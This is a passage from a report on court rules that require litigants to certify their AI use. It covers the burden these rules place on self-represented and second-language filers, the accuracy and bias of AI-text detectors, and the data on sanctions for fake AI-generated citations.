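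If the complaint quotes a case, she must also find the quotation and confirm its page number. Free copies often lack the printed page numbers, which originate with commercial publishers. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 19.9% of the opinions that AI checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. She should also find out whether a later court has overruled the case. CourtListener does not label cases as good or bad law, but the Free Law Project offers a search for later opinions that cite a given case. She could read those one by one.

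Even then she would not know what the chatbot had left out. Williams points out that nothing in a document reveals a missing authority, so the only way to find one is to redo the research. A certificate that covers only the document's citations doesn't require this, but a person who has spent hours on those ten cases may reasonably think she has checked her complaint.

She could give the job to another AI system, but results so far are mixed. GPT-5, given search tools and up to 30 steps per excerpt, found 84.4% of the errors that Liu and colleagues had planted in excerpts from legal briefs, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code running Opus 4.8 was correct in 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors. GPT-5 typically took about 15 steps per excerpt, though the median excerpt had just two citations. Newer models may do better, but a free chatbot without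 access to a legal database is limited by the same gaps in the public record as its user.

Much of this trouble is particular to the United States. In Canada, a nonprofit called CanLII publishes court judgments from every jurisdiction for free, with nearly complete coverage since 2001. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII". Checking that a case exists, which is the check behind the Canadian Federal Court's AI notice, therefore costs a litigant much less in Canada than it would in the United States, although she would still have to read the case to know what it decided.

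### Fear of getting it wrong

A certificate can also make people anxious, and cautious people have more reason to worry than careless ones. Someone who signs an oath like Judge Moe's while unsure what counts as AI, or whether she has understood ten judicial opinions, risks a penalty for an honest mistake. Christensen and colleagues note that uncertainty about the outcome can make a form stressful, and that some people take a demand for documentation as a sign of mistrust.

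Some people may respond by giving up AI. Grossman predicted to Law360 that lawyers would choose not to use it if they had to save every prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that people without lawyers may also abandon it if they face heavy sanctions and have no reliable way to verify citations. A lawyer who gives up AI still has a law degree and probably a paid research service, while a self-represented litigant may lose the only help she had. Nobody has counted how many people make this choice. Some of them might be better off, since a person who writes a plain account of what happened won't submit citations that AI made up.

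### What small obstacles do to people seeking benefits

The best evidence on who gives up when paperwork gets harder comes from disability benefits. The US Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices from 2000 onward. Staff in those offices helped people complete long applications but did not decide who was disabled. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose nearest office would close more than two years later. They found that the timing of closings was effectively random, though the choice of offices was not, so differences that appeared after a closing were probably due to it.

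Applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%, and both declines lasted at least two years. Applications fell by 14% among high school dropouts, 7% among high school graduates and 5% among college graduates. They also fell by 11% among people who had earned under $5,000 a year before applying, compared with 4% among people who had earned over $25,000. The drop was largest, at 34%, among people with moderately severe conditions, whom officials typically turned down at first and approved on appeal.

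When an office closed, the average wait at neighboring offices rose by only about five minutes, and the drive to the nearest open office by about ten. Deshpande and Li attribute about half of the resulting drop in applications to congestion at the remaining offices and only 4% to the longer drive. People gave up a chance at benefits worth far more than the inconvenience, and those with the least schooling did so most often.

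A court certificate differs from the closings because it adds a task rather than taking away help that people were using. A tenant facing eviction also has to respond or lose, while a disability applicant chooses to apply. The study is still good evidence that a modest obstacle can have large and unequal effects, and that these are hard to predict from the size of the obstacle on paper.

In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) tested the effect of making an application easier. They identified about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who probably qualified for food assistance but were not receiving it, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group got nothing new, the second got a letter and a reminder postcard about their likely eligibility, and the third got nearly the same mailing with a number to call for help with the application. After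 nine months, 6% of the first group had enrolled, compared with 11% of the second and 18% of the third. In the terms of the burden framework, the letter reduced the learning cost and the phone help reduced the compliance cost, and each raised enrollment.

Christensen and colleagues attribute such patterns to a catch-22. Poverty, illness and old age make people more likely to need the state, and also wear down the mental abilities that paperwork requires, such as planning ahead, staying on task and noticing one's own errors. Their article is theoretical and uses other people's studies as illustrations, with no new data. One of those studies covers a situation quite similar to a court rejecting a defective filing. It found that among people receiving cash welfare in the United States, those in deep poverty and those with less education were more likely to lose their benefits because they failed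 to meet procedural requirements.

### Do hurdles screen out weak claims?

Economists have a respectable argument that a burden can be useful. In 1982 Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser proposed that a hurdle can direct help to those who need it, because people with better options won't bother. If a benefit requires an afternoon in a queue, a well-paid person loses more by waiting than a poor person does and is more likely to stay away. A judge could make a similar argument about certificates. Someone with a serious claim will spend an evening on the requirement, while someone who had a chatbot produce a lawsuit in ten minutes may not.

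In a simplified version of Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's model, the cost of applying is *hk + c*, where *h* is the size of the hurdle, *k* is how heavily that kind of hurdle weighs on a particular group, and *c* is the individual's own cost. If the hurdle takes time, *k* is larger for people who are better off, because they could sell that time at a higher wage, so raising *h* drives away those who need help least. If the hurdle is a difficult form, *k* may be larger for people with less ability, in which case raising *h* drives away those the program was meant for. Deshpande and Li show the same reversal in an appendix, where they replace the time cost in Nichols and Zeckhauser's model with a cognitive one.

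Real programs have produced both results. When a program in Indonesia replaced automatic enrollment with applications in person, it screened out richer households in particular, as Deshpande and Li acknowledge in their review of earlier work. The Pennsylvania experiment also partly supports the economists, because making the application easier brought in less needy people. Those who enrolled because of a letter or phone help had higher incomes and better health than those who enrolled without either, and were more likely to be white and to speak mainly English. But the 70% who never called in response to the mailing looked needier than those who did, so the easier process may have failed to reach the people with the greatest difficulties.

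The disability results contradict the economists' view, and Deshpande and Li offer a simple test that would also work for courts. A hurdle improves selection only if the number of successful applicants falls by a smaller percentage than the number of applicants. After the office closings, successful applicants fell by 16% and applicants by 10%. The ratio of what remained was 0.84 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.93, so an application was about 7% less likely to succeed than before. If a certificate rule cut filings by 10% and well-founded claims by only 5%, the ratio would be about 1.06, and the rule would be screening as its defenders hope. No court has published the figures needed for this calculation.

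Reading a judge's order and ten judicial opinions takes skill as well as time, so the certificate is probably hardest for people who read with difficulty. How well someone reads has little to do with whether her employer broke the law. In *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?*, Moynihan gives voter registration as an example of a hurdle that sorts people by something other than merit. He writes that registered voters turn out at about the same rate whether they are rich or poor, and that the voting gap between rich and poor comes from registration.

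Everyone in a queue has to wait, but anyone can sign a certificate without checking that it is true. The requirement is almost no burden to a person who files junk and doesn't care whether the filing is true, while a person who takes the oath seriously bears the full burden. If the requirement deters people, it may deter the more scrupulous ones. Penalties work against this, but only when someone notices the false statement.

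### A worked example

The numbers below are made up for illustration and do not come from any study. They show how the parts of the burden combine:

Hours per filing = L/n + V + pS

L is the time it takes to learn the rule, and n is the number of filings over which the person spreads that time. V is the time spent checking the document, p is the chance of a procedural error, and S is the number of hours it takes to correct one.

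| Illustrative values | Lawyer | First-time filer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning time, L | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Filings it is spread over, n | 50 | 2 |
| Checking time, V | 0.25 hours | 3 hours |
| Chance of an error, p | 1% | 15% |
| Hours an error costs, S | 10 | 20 |
| **Total per filing** | **0.37 hours** | **7.5 hours** |
| Total without checking | 0.12 hours | 4.5 hours |

The lawyer spends about 22 minutes, while the first-time filer spends a full working day. Three hours may even be too low an estimate for her checking, since with ten citations she would have only 18 minutes each to find the case, read it and confirm that it supports her point.

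A defender of certificates could fairly object that most of this work has nothing to do with the certificate. Rule 11(b) already makes federal filers responsible for their papers, and New York has a similar rule. A person who cites ten cases should check them even if no one asks about AI. On that view, V shouldn't count toward the rule's burden. Without it, the figures are 0.12 hours for the lawyer and 4.5 for the first-time filer, and the difference between them falls from about 7.1 hours to about 4.4.

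The objection is right about most of the checking but probably not all. Moe's certificate may require more reading than Rule 11 would, in which case it adds to the work. A certificate may also prompt people to do checks they were already required to do but would have skipped, which adds hours of work without adding any legal obligation. Whether that work counts as a burden or as the whole purpose of the certificate depends on how many false citations it prevents.

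The remaining gap doesn't depend on assuming that first-time filers make many errors. If the first-time filer were as careful as the lawyer, with a 1% chance of a mistake, she would still spend 1.7 hours per filing, excluding checking, compared with the lawyer's 0.12. Most of that difference comes from spreading the learning time over two filings instead of fifty.

The gap widens further when judges issue different orders. If the lawyer's fifty filings went to ten judges with ten different orders, each taking an hour to learn, her learning time would rise from 0.02 to 0.2 hours per filing, an increase of about 11 minutes. If the first-time filer's case moved to a second judge after her first filing, and she needed another three hours to learn that judge's different certificate, her learning time would rise from 1.5 to 3 hours per filing.

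The formula may also explain why some people will sign without checking. For the first-time filer, skipping the check saves three hours, and a penalized error takes up twenty. Skipping therefore saves time on average unless it raises the chance of a penalty by more than 15 percentage points. Hours are an incomplete measure, though. They don't cover a lost case, a perjury charge or a sleepless night, and an hour that a client pays for is not the same as an unpaid hour taken from a shift at work.

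### Colorado's warning about verification steps

A subcommittee on AI and self-represented parties discusses this problem in the Legal Technology Advisory Committee's *Outline of Issues* (February 16, 2026), published by the Colorado courts. It warns that verification steps that are easy for a tech-savvy litigant may be "a nearly insurmountable barrier" for someone with limited English, little time or little computer experience. It adds that the people most likely to need AI for legal help are also the least likely to be able to meet demanding conditions for using it. Guidance that treats everyone alike can therefore shut out some of these people.

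The subcommittee advises keeping verification realistic for people who have no legal training, cannot use Westlaw and may struggle to understand a judicial opinion on their own. An instruction to read and confirm every cited case would be unrealistic for many people in Colorado's family and debt cases. The outline is a list of discussion points without supporting data, and it mainly covers the design of AI tools and guidance for their users. It doesn't evaluate court certificates, and the Legal Technology Advisory Committee had not adopted it as policy.

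The subcommittee still thinks checking is necessary. It warns that a confident but wrong AI answer can leave a litigant worse off than if she had filed nothing, and that the people least able to spot such an error are probably also the least able to repair it. It proposes shifting some of the work to the software, which would check as many of its own sources as it can before leaving the rest to the litigant. For now, people without lawyers can easily turn to general chatbots that no court designed or approved, and a certificate leaves these litigants to do all the checking themselves.

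## What do the rules mean for people writing in a second language?

Suppose a woman writes her side of a dispute in Spanish, has an AI system translate it into English, then corrects the English with a separate grammar tool. The facts and arguments are all hers. One court would require a sentence disclosing the translation but nothing about the grammar tool, while another would forbid both tools.

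### One filing under three rules

In Canada's Federal Court she would have to declare the translation but probably not the grammar correction. She could not learn this from the court's notice alone, which never mentions translation. Justice Diner applied the notice to translation in a YouTube video. He also said that someone who drafts and translates a text alone may use AI for minor touch-ups without declaring it, according to Schmitz (2025) in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*. Schmitz also reported that Paul Crampton, then the chief justice, said the requirement covers AI translations because they may be inaccurate.

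Her declaration would have to cover the whole document, since AI supplied every English sentence. An opponent could not use it to narrow the search for mistakes, as they could with the court's sample wording, which points to paragraphs 20 to 30. The exemption for tools that only suggest changes should cover the grammar tool, unless it rewrites a whole paragraph at one click. According to Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024), the first version of the notice, from December 2023, applied to AI that created or generated "new content". Under that wording, she could have argued that a translation of her own account contained nothing new.

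Judge Berger's order in Florida would make a writer who had her text translated choose between two certifications. If she used a chatbot, she used generative AI and must certify that a person reviewed its language for accuracy. If she used a dedicated translation program, the answer is less clear, because Berger doesn't define generative AI, and such a program writes new sentences but only as translations of existing ones. A cautious person would sign the certification about human review in either case.

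In Ohio, Judge Boyko's ban on AI exempts legal databases and search engines but not translation tools. Read literally, his order means that people who need a translator must either write the English themselves or find a person to translate it, and a relative's translation would comply even if it was poor.

### Checking English you can't read well

Reviewing a translation requires judging the English, and a person who could do that easily might not have needed the translation. Berger's wording seems to let a bilingual friend do the review. Without one, the woman could have a second tool translate the English back into Spanish and compare the result with her original. That would probably catch a missing sentence or a lost "not", but it could miss a mistranslated legal term. For example, *demanda* can mean a lawsuit. If the first tool wrongly wrote "demand", the second might translate that back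 into *demanda*, and she wouldn't see the error.

The certificate itself can be hard to understand in a second language. Someone who needed AI to translate her complaint will probably need it again to understand an oath like Judge Moe's.

Canada's Federal Court uses AI to assist the language specialists who translate its decisions, and its registry has a quality control system. These are sensible precautions against the inaccuracy that worried Crampton, but few people without a lawyer could arrange the same for themselves.

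### Immigration cases in Canada

Canada's Federal Court reviews the decisions of immigration officials and refugee tribunals, so its AI notice applies to many people who may have learned English or French late. According to Schmitz, the court averaged about 6,000 applications for judicial review a year before the pandemic and expected about 24,000 in 2024, an increase due particularly to immigration cases. Nobody appears to have counted how many of those applicants write in a second language or have no lawyer.

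The notice has no separate version for immigration applicants, so a refugee claimant without a lawyer has the same duty as a corporate law firm. The court also urges her to check any AI-generated content, and suggests official court websites and CanLII as reliable sources of law. In practice guidelines of June 2025, the court warned parties and lawyers that failure to declare can lead to an order to pay costs, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. Diner, the judge who explained the translation rule, is now chief justice of the court that applies it, according to So (2026), in *Alan Diner issues special order for immigration, citizenship matters*.

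An applicant has to say in the first paragraph whether AI wrote any of her argument. The notice doesn't require the same disclosure for the official record of the decision she is challenging, because it excludes records that tribunals and other decision-makers submit. Decision-makers make mistakes with citations too. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reported that a Federal Court judge found in November 2026 that an adjudicator had relied on a "phantom" citation in removing the refugee status of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. A phantom citation does not prove that AI was involved.

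### Weaker answers to less fluent requests

People who write to a chatbot in weak English may also get worse text back, which leaves them more to check. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had an AI model translate real chatbot requests from Chinese into English at several levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 openly available models and had another AI model grade the answers on a five-point scale.

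The answers rarely repeated the prompt's spelling and grammar mistakes, but they tended to match its vocabulary, organization and depth of ideas. A thin, poorly organized request therefore got a thinner answer. The quality of the answer rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each step up a four-point scale in one aspect of fluency. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 0.12 to 0.42 points, compared with about 0.21 from making a model ten times larger.

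The effect is modest, and the experiment did not closely resemble legal work. Software simulated the non-native English, and the requests were for general writing tasks. Zhou and colleagues looked only at the first answer, though a real person could ask for corrections. The AI grader agreed only moderately with two human graders (a correlation of 0.55). The researchers also did not count false citations, so the claim that weaker English means more legal checking is an inference.

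The woman in the example could avoid some of this by writing her requests in Spanish, which chatbots handle well. Speakers of languages with less text online have a harder choice. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations held in 2024 with Microsoft's free chatbot and found that people used English disproportionately where AI worked poorly in their own language. Models have improved since then, but a speaker of one of these languages may still have to choose between getting a weak answer in her own language and writing a weak request in English.

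### What a truthful declaration reveals

A litigant who declares that AI translated her whole filing also tells the judge and her opponent that she doesn't write English well. The Federal Court has promised not to hold the declaration against her, but that promise doesn't bind the opposing lawyer. In a refugee case, where credibility is often in dispute, the lawyer might look for differences between her written and spoken accounts, and the AI translation could have caused some of them.

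The best measurements of how readers treat second-language writers who use AI come from universities. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyzed 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation, and from 2023 the statement also excluded generative AI. In 2025, the commercial detector GPTZero classified at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. So the signed statement did not stop most international applicants, who had the most to gain from AI. Essay quality rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially among international applicants, and mainly in grammar, style and clarity.

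Applicants with AI-written essays were nevertheless less likely to get in. After adjusting for about 400 application characteristics, Isley and colleagues estimated that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points for the typical applicant who used AI. When they also adjusted for essay quality, the estimate for the typical applicant rose to about 6 points. The admissions office did not use detectors, so these applicants were probably rejected more often because readers recognized the style. Differences that the application files don't record could also explain part of the gap.

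This evidence applies to courts only in part. An admissions essay tests how well someone writes, and a program that bans AI has a reason to mark down applicants who use it. A judge isn't grading prose, usually has to give reasons, and in most courts with AI rules is considering a use the rules allow. Applicants to a master's program also have far more schooling than most people who answer a debt suit. But the applicants and the litigants probably use AI for the same reason, to sound like people who grew up with the language. The university data show that readers can penalize such AI use without a formal policy of doing so.

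Researchers writing in a second language can pay a native speaker to edit their academic manuscripts, an option few litigants have. Since a person did the work, the researchers have no AI use to declare. The woman with the Spanish draft would also have nothing to declare if she could afford a human translator. A rule that requires people to disclose AI translation but not human translation therefore falls hardest on those who can't afford a translator.

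### Why plain English can look like AI

Disclosure rules can also harm people who wrote every word themselves, if a reader or software concludes that they didn't. AI-text detectors estimate how likely it is that AI wrote a document. Some are models trained on examples of human and AI writing, and others measure how predictable the wording is, because chatbots tend to choose likely words.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measure it with a quantity called entropy:

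H = −(1/N) × the sum of log P(each word, given the words before it)

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, based on the probability the model gave each word or word fragment before seeing it. A perplexity of 12 means that each word was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely words. People with a small English vocabulary use common words in common combinations, so their writing gets a low score, and a detector based on perplexity can mistake it for a chatbot's.

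In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, but only 5.1% of the American ones. All seven mislabeled the same 19.8% of the TOEFL essays. Al Ali and colleagues later measured the same two sets and found an average entropy of 2.5 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones, equivalent to perplexities of about 12 and 20.

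Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports that the detectors made far fewer mistakes on the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more mistakes on the American essays after ChatGPT simplified theirs. This means that in 2023 a student could use AI to avoid being falsely accused of using it.

The two sets of essays were small and differed in topic and writers' ages as well as first language. The detectors are also now more than three years old.

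### Have newer detectors closed the gap?

The best commercial detectors seem to have closed much of the gap in false flags between first- and second-language writers, at least for longer pieces written without any AI help. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays that Isley and colleagues studied from the three admission cycles before ChatGPT. They found no higher rate of false flags among international applicants or applicants who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. Shah and Levy found only one flag among federal complaints from before 2023, but lawyers probably wrote many of those complaints, so this is weak evidence about people writing in a second language.

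*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written Russian, describes a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems were more likely to call an essay AI-written if its author was learning English. It also describes a 2025 audit of four detectors by Jabarian and Imas. The freely available ones mistook up to 78% of human text for AI writing, and only one commercial detector still worked when the auditors allowed at most 0.5% of human texts to be wrongly flagged.

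The risk that a non-native writer's work is wrongly flagged as AI-written depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native writers, using the records of an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. On documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have written them, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100%. Some of the highest rates may result from applying the same cutoff to every tool. The study included no commercial detectors and no native writers for comparison, so it shows how unreliable a free tool can be, but not whether it is biased against non-native writers.

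The detector Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 25.2% of the manuscripts in Park and colleagues' test. If 1,000 people filed documents and 200 of them used AI, a detector with that false-flag rate would wrongly flag about 200 of the other 800, roughly as many people as used AI. A detector with a rate of 0.5% would wrongly flag four.

The cause of false flags may also be broader than weak English. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) compared ten groups of human writing at settings that caught 90% of AI text. Formal essays by native speakers had a false-flag rate of 8%, compared with about 0.1% for essays by learners of English. At the default setting, the rate for text in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, was 46.5%, but it fell to zero after recalibration. A person who pastes a document into a detector gets the default setting. Legal papers are formal and full of stock phrases, so they may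 be hard to classify correctly whoever writes them.

Al Ali and colleagues found that AI detectors had no consistent bias against non-native writers of Czech, whose essays were less predictable than those of native speakers. A limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable, but grammar mistakes make it less predictable, and in Czech the mistakes had the larger effect because there are many more word endings to get wrong. This suggests a problem for the woman with the grammar tool, since correcting her errors removes some of what made her English look human-written.

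Detectors often flag human writing that AI has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of academic abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that even "extremely minor" polishing by an older model led Pangram to flag 42.56% of human-written samples and GPTZero to flag 64.71%. The detectors are not exactly wrong, because AI did edit the text. But the Canadian notice excuses this kind of help when the writer makes the changes by hand, so a person could follow the notice and still file a document that a detector labels as AI-written.

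### Autistic writers

Second-language writers may not be the only people at risk. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. After adjusting for length and style, they found the odds of a flag were about 25% higher for the autism forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the difference was about 50%.

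The absolute gap is less than one post in 200, and the detector dates from before ChatGPT. Chambers and Kelley had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. The posts from the autism forums were not more predictable than the others, so the explanation for second-language writers doesn't seem to apply, and the researchers did not find another. The study is a reason to test current detectors on autistic writers, but it is weak evidence of how those detectors would perform.

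### How much do courts rely on detectors?

Nobody appears to have counted how often judges or opposing lawyers run a filing through a detector. Courts have usually caught undisclosed AI use through mistakes in the document. The Federal Court first ordered a lawyer to pay costs personally after two fake citations, and inaccuracies also led to Essandoh's admission in Texas. Diner said he expected opposing lawyers to do most of the checking, with help from the court's law clerks. So far, false accusations based on detectors are documented in education but only plausible in court.

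Readers can also mistake human writing for AI writing without using software. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to decide whether essays came from a person or from AI. Given one essay of each kind, the staff would have rated the AI one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the essays they suspected, GPTZero classified 67.8% as AI-written, so if the detector was right, about a third of their suspicions were wrong. Judges may do better because they read a great deal of legal prose, but no one seems to have tested them.

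A disclosure rule makes such a suspicion more serious. In a court like Berger's, someone who used no AI files a signed statement saying so, so anyone who suspects AI use is also accusing the signer of lying to a judge. The signer then has to prove that she didn't use AI. Drafts and a document's editing history would help. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends using such evidence, including keystroke records, to support or correct a detector's verdict. But someone who wrote two lines by hand on a court form has no keystroke records, and the paper warns that detectors are much less accurate on short texts.

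## What happens when the certificate is missing or false?

When someone leaves out a required AI declaration, usually nothing happens, because the court never learns that the person used AI. Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration since December 2023. In CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*, Paul Crampton, then the chief justice, said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 contained one. In May 2025 the count was four or five, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025).

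Crampton suggested three explanations: people weren't using AI, didn't know about the requirement, or were ignoring it on purpose. The first is hard to believe, because the minutes record that over half of the people at a recent immigration meeting raised their hands to say they used AI. They may not all have used it to write court documents, and the notice exempts tools that only suggest changes. But if 1% of the 2024 filings had contained AI-generated text, about 280 should have come with a declaration. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 3.5% of American federal complaints from that year, and at the same rate about 980 Canadian filings should have come with one.

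Ignorance is a more likely explanation for people without lawyers, because no professional body sends them notices. Some lawyers may believe in good faith that their use of AI falls below the threshold. At the May 2025 meeting, a lawyer for the intellectual property bar was still asking when the declaration was necessary. The court has not published a breakdown of the declarations by type of filer, so outsiders cannot tell whether lawyers or self-represented litigants comply less often.

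Because so few people comply, judges find out about AI use mainly through mistakes. When the other side can't find a cited case, the judge asks where it came from, and the missing declaration becomes a second offense. Someone who checks the AI's citations well can skip the declaration at little risk, but checking is hard without a paid database, and people who can't do it well are the ones likely to face questions. In practice, the rule mostly adds to the trouble of people whose errors were noticed, though it applies to everyone who uses AI to write a filing.

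The few people who do declare attract more scrutiny. Crampton told Schmitz that declarations are meant to let the other side look more closely at the citations and evidence. The court's promise not to hold a declaration against the filer doesn't bind the other side. In *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) argues that honest filers should never be worse off than silent ones. He found that only 19 of the 249 bodies require parties to disclose AI use.

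A certificate that everyone must sign, like Judge Berger's in Florida, solves part of this problem, because a clerk can see that it is missing without guessing whether the filer used AI. But a filer who used no AI and left out the certificate because they never saw the order is now as much in violation as one who hid their AI use. Universal certificates also don't help a judge find people who falsely certify that they used no AI.

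### Penalties written into the orders

Berger's order for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida has one of the harshest penalty clauses. She may strike a noncompliant filing without considering its substance or allowing a corrected version. For numerous failures to certify, or to check AI-generated content properly, she promises sanctions up to dismissal of claims with prejudice (the person can't bring them again), default and referral to a licensing authority.

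Only lawyers face the referral. Dismissal and default penalize the party, whoever wrote the papers. A client who loses a case because their lawyer forgot the certificate may be able to sue the lawyer, but a self-represented litigant has nobody else to hold responsible.

Other judges are less specific. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Standing Order Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Judge Ernest Gonzalez extended a certificate he already used in criminal cases to all cases, including those of people without lawyers. He lists fines, education programs and reports to disciplinary boards as possible sanctions for filings with unsupported legal claims, but doesn't say what will happen if an accurate filing lacks its certificate. Williams explains that if a New York judge adopts the state's model rule, filing a document certifies that the filer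 reviewed it. The certificate therefore can't be missing, although a filer who reviewed the document badly can still face sanctions.

In American federal courts, Rule 83(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure offers some protection against these clauses. It bars a judge from penalizing someone for breaking a requirement found only in the judge's own orders, unless that person had actual notice of the requirement in that case. So a newcomer who never received the standing order has a good defense, but she has to know about the rule to raise it. She also loses the defense if a clerk mails her the order on the first day of the case.

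### When the deadline has passed

If a judge strikes a document, the court treats it as though the person had never filed it. The person can file another if the deadline hasn't passed and the judge allows it. After the deadline, they may lose the chance to file at all, and possibly the case.

A defendant in federal court usually has 21 days to answer a complaint. If she files on day 20 without the certificate and the judge strikes her answer on day 40, she has no answer on file, and the plaintiff can ask the court for a default. Later in a case, a party usually has a few weeks to oppose a request for summary judgment, in which the other side argues that the facts are so clear that no trial is necessary. If the judge strikes the opposition, the judge may treat the other side's version of the facts as undisputed.

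Judges can forgive lateness, and many would in these circumstances, but the person has to ask, usually by filing another document that needs its own certificate. A lawyer would know to do this the same day, but someone without a lawyer may not understand from the word "stricken" that she needs to do anything. Nobody appears to have counted how often judges have struck filings only because a certificate was missing, so the clause may be mainly a warning.

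A plaintiff often can't know which judge's certificate to attach to her complaint, because courts generally assign a judge after she files it.

### False certificates signed in good faith

A certificate can also be false without anyone lying. In Ontario, parties must certify that every case cited in their written argument is authentic. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, points out that a person who doesn't know that AI invents cases will sign believing the cases are real. The judge then can't rely on the certificate, and the signer has to answer for a false statement.

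Verification filings don't always prevent false citations. In *Smith v. Santander Consumer USA*, an Indiana case from November 2025, a self-represented plaintiff who had cited a nonexistent case got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index". According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the index contained more invented material.

Perjury requires that the signer not believe the statement, so a person who sincerely thought her citations were real has not committed it, even under an oath like Judge Moe's. Rule 11 is stricter because it requires a reasonable inquiry, so a sincere person who checked nothing can still be fined. A certificate that mentions perjury without explaining this distinction may frighten people who have little reason to fear prosecution.

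### Who gets caught

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the main record of AI errors in court. His database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations, and some in which the AI use was only alleged. He doesn't try to track all fake citations or all AI use in court filings, so a filing with a missing declaration but no errors would not normally appear.

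Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better AI models for most of the decline, though the counts for recent quarters may still grow as he finds older decisions. He doesn't regard the problem as a major one.

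Most of the cases worldwide involve people without lawyers, while more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on October 12, 2026, of which 885 (about 59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The self-represented share was also about 59% in 2025, based on yearly figures in Langham (2026), *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*.

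That share is high, given that cases with a self-represented party made up only about 17% of federal civil cases in fiscal 2025, excluding prisoners' suits. The comparison is imperfect because the database also covers state courts and appeals, but it suggests that people without lawyers get caught more often than their share of cases would predict. They may use AI more or check it less. Their opponents, who usually have lawyers and research databases, may also be better at spotting errors. The data can't separate these causes.

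The cases against lawyers also mostly involve those with few resources. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases from the database and found that 90% of the 129 law firms and offices involved were solo practices or firms of up to 25 lawyers. Some of this reflects how common small firms are in the United States, and large firms may resolve such problems before a judge writes about them.

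None of these figures is a rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain unnoticed AI errors. The number of filings written with AI is certainly far larger than the number of cases in Charlotin's database. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases. Most of those suits may be accurate. The database covers only the small group of people whose mistakes an opponent or judge found and a court then discussed in writing.

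### Do judges punish lawyers more?

The most systematic comparison by type of filer is Macintosh Zheng's *Inconsistent consequences* (2026), which covers Canada. He tracked every publicly available decision from February 2024 to June 2026 that flagged a fictitious citation or another misuse of AI, and found 177. The court or tribunal did nothing in 60 of them and gave a warning in 82. In the other 35 it imposed what he classes as a serious sanction, such as an order to pay costs, a referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings or the striking of a filing.

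| Canadian decisions on AI misuse | Number | Share with a serious sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented party | 150 | 15.3% |
| Represented party | 27 | 44.4% |
| Decided by a court | 74 | 37.8% |
| Decided by a tribunal | 103 | 6.8% |

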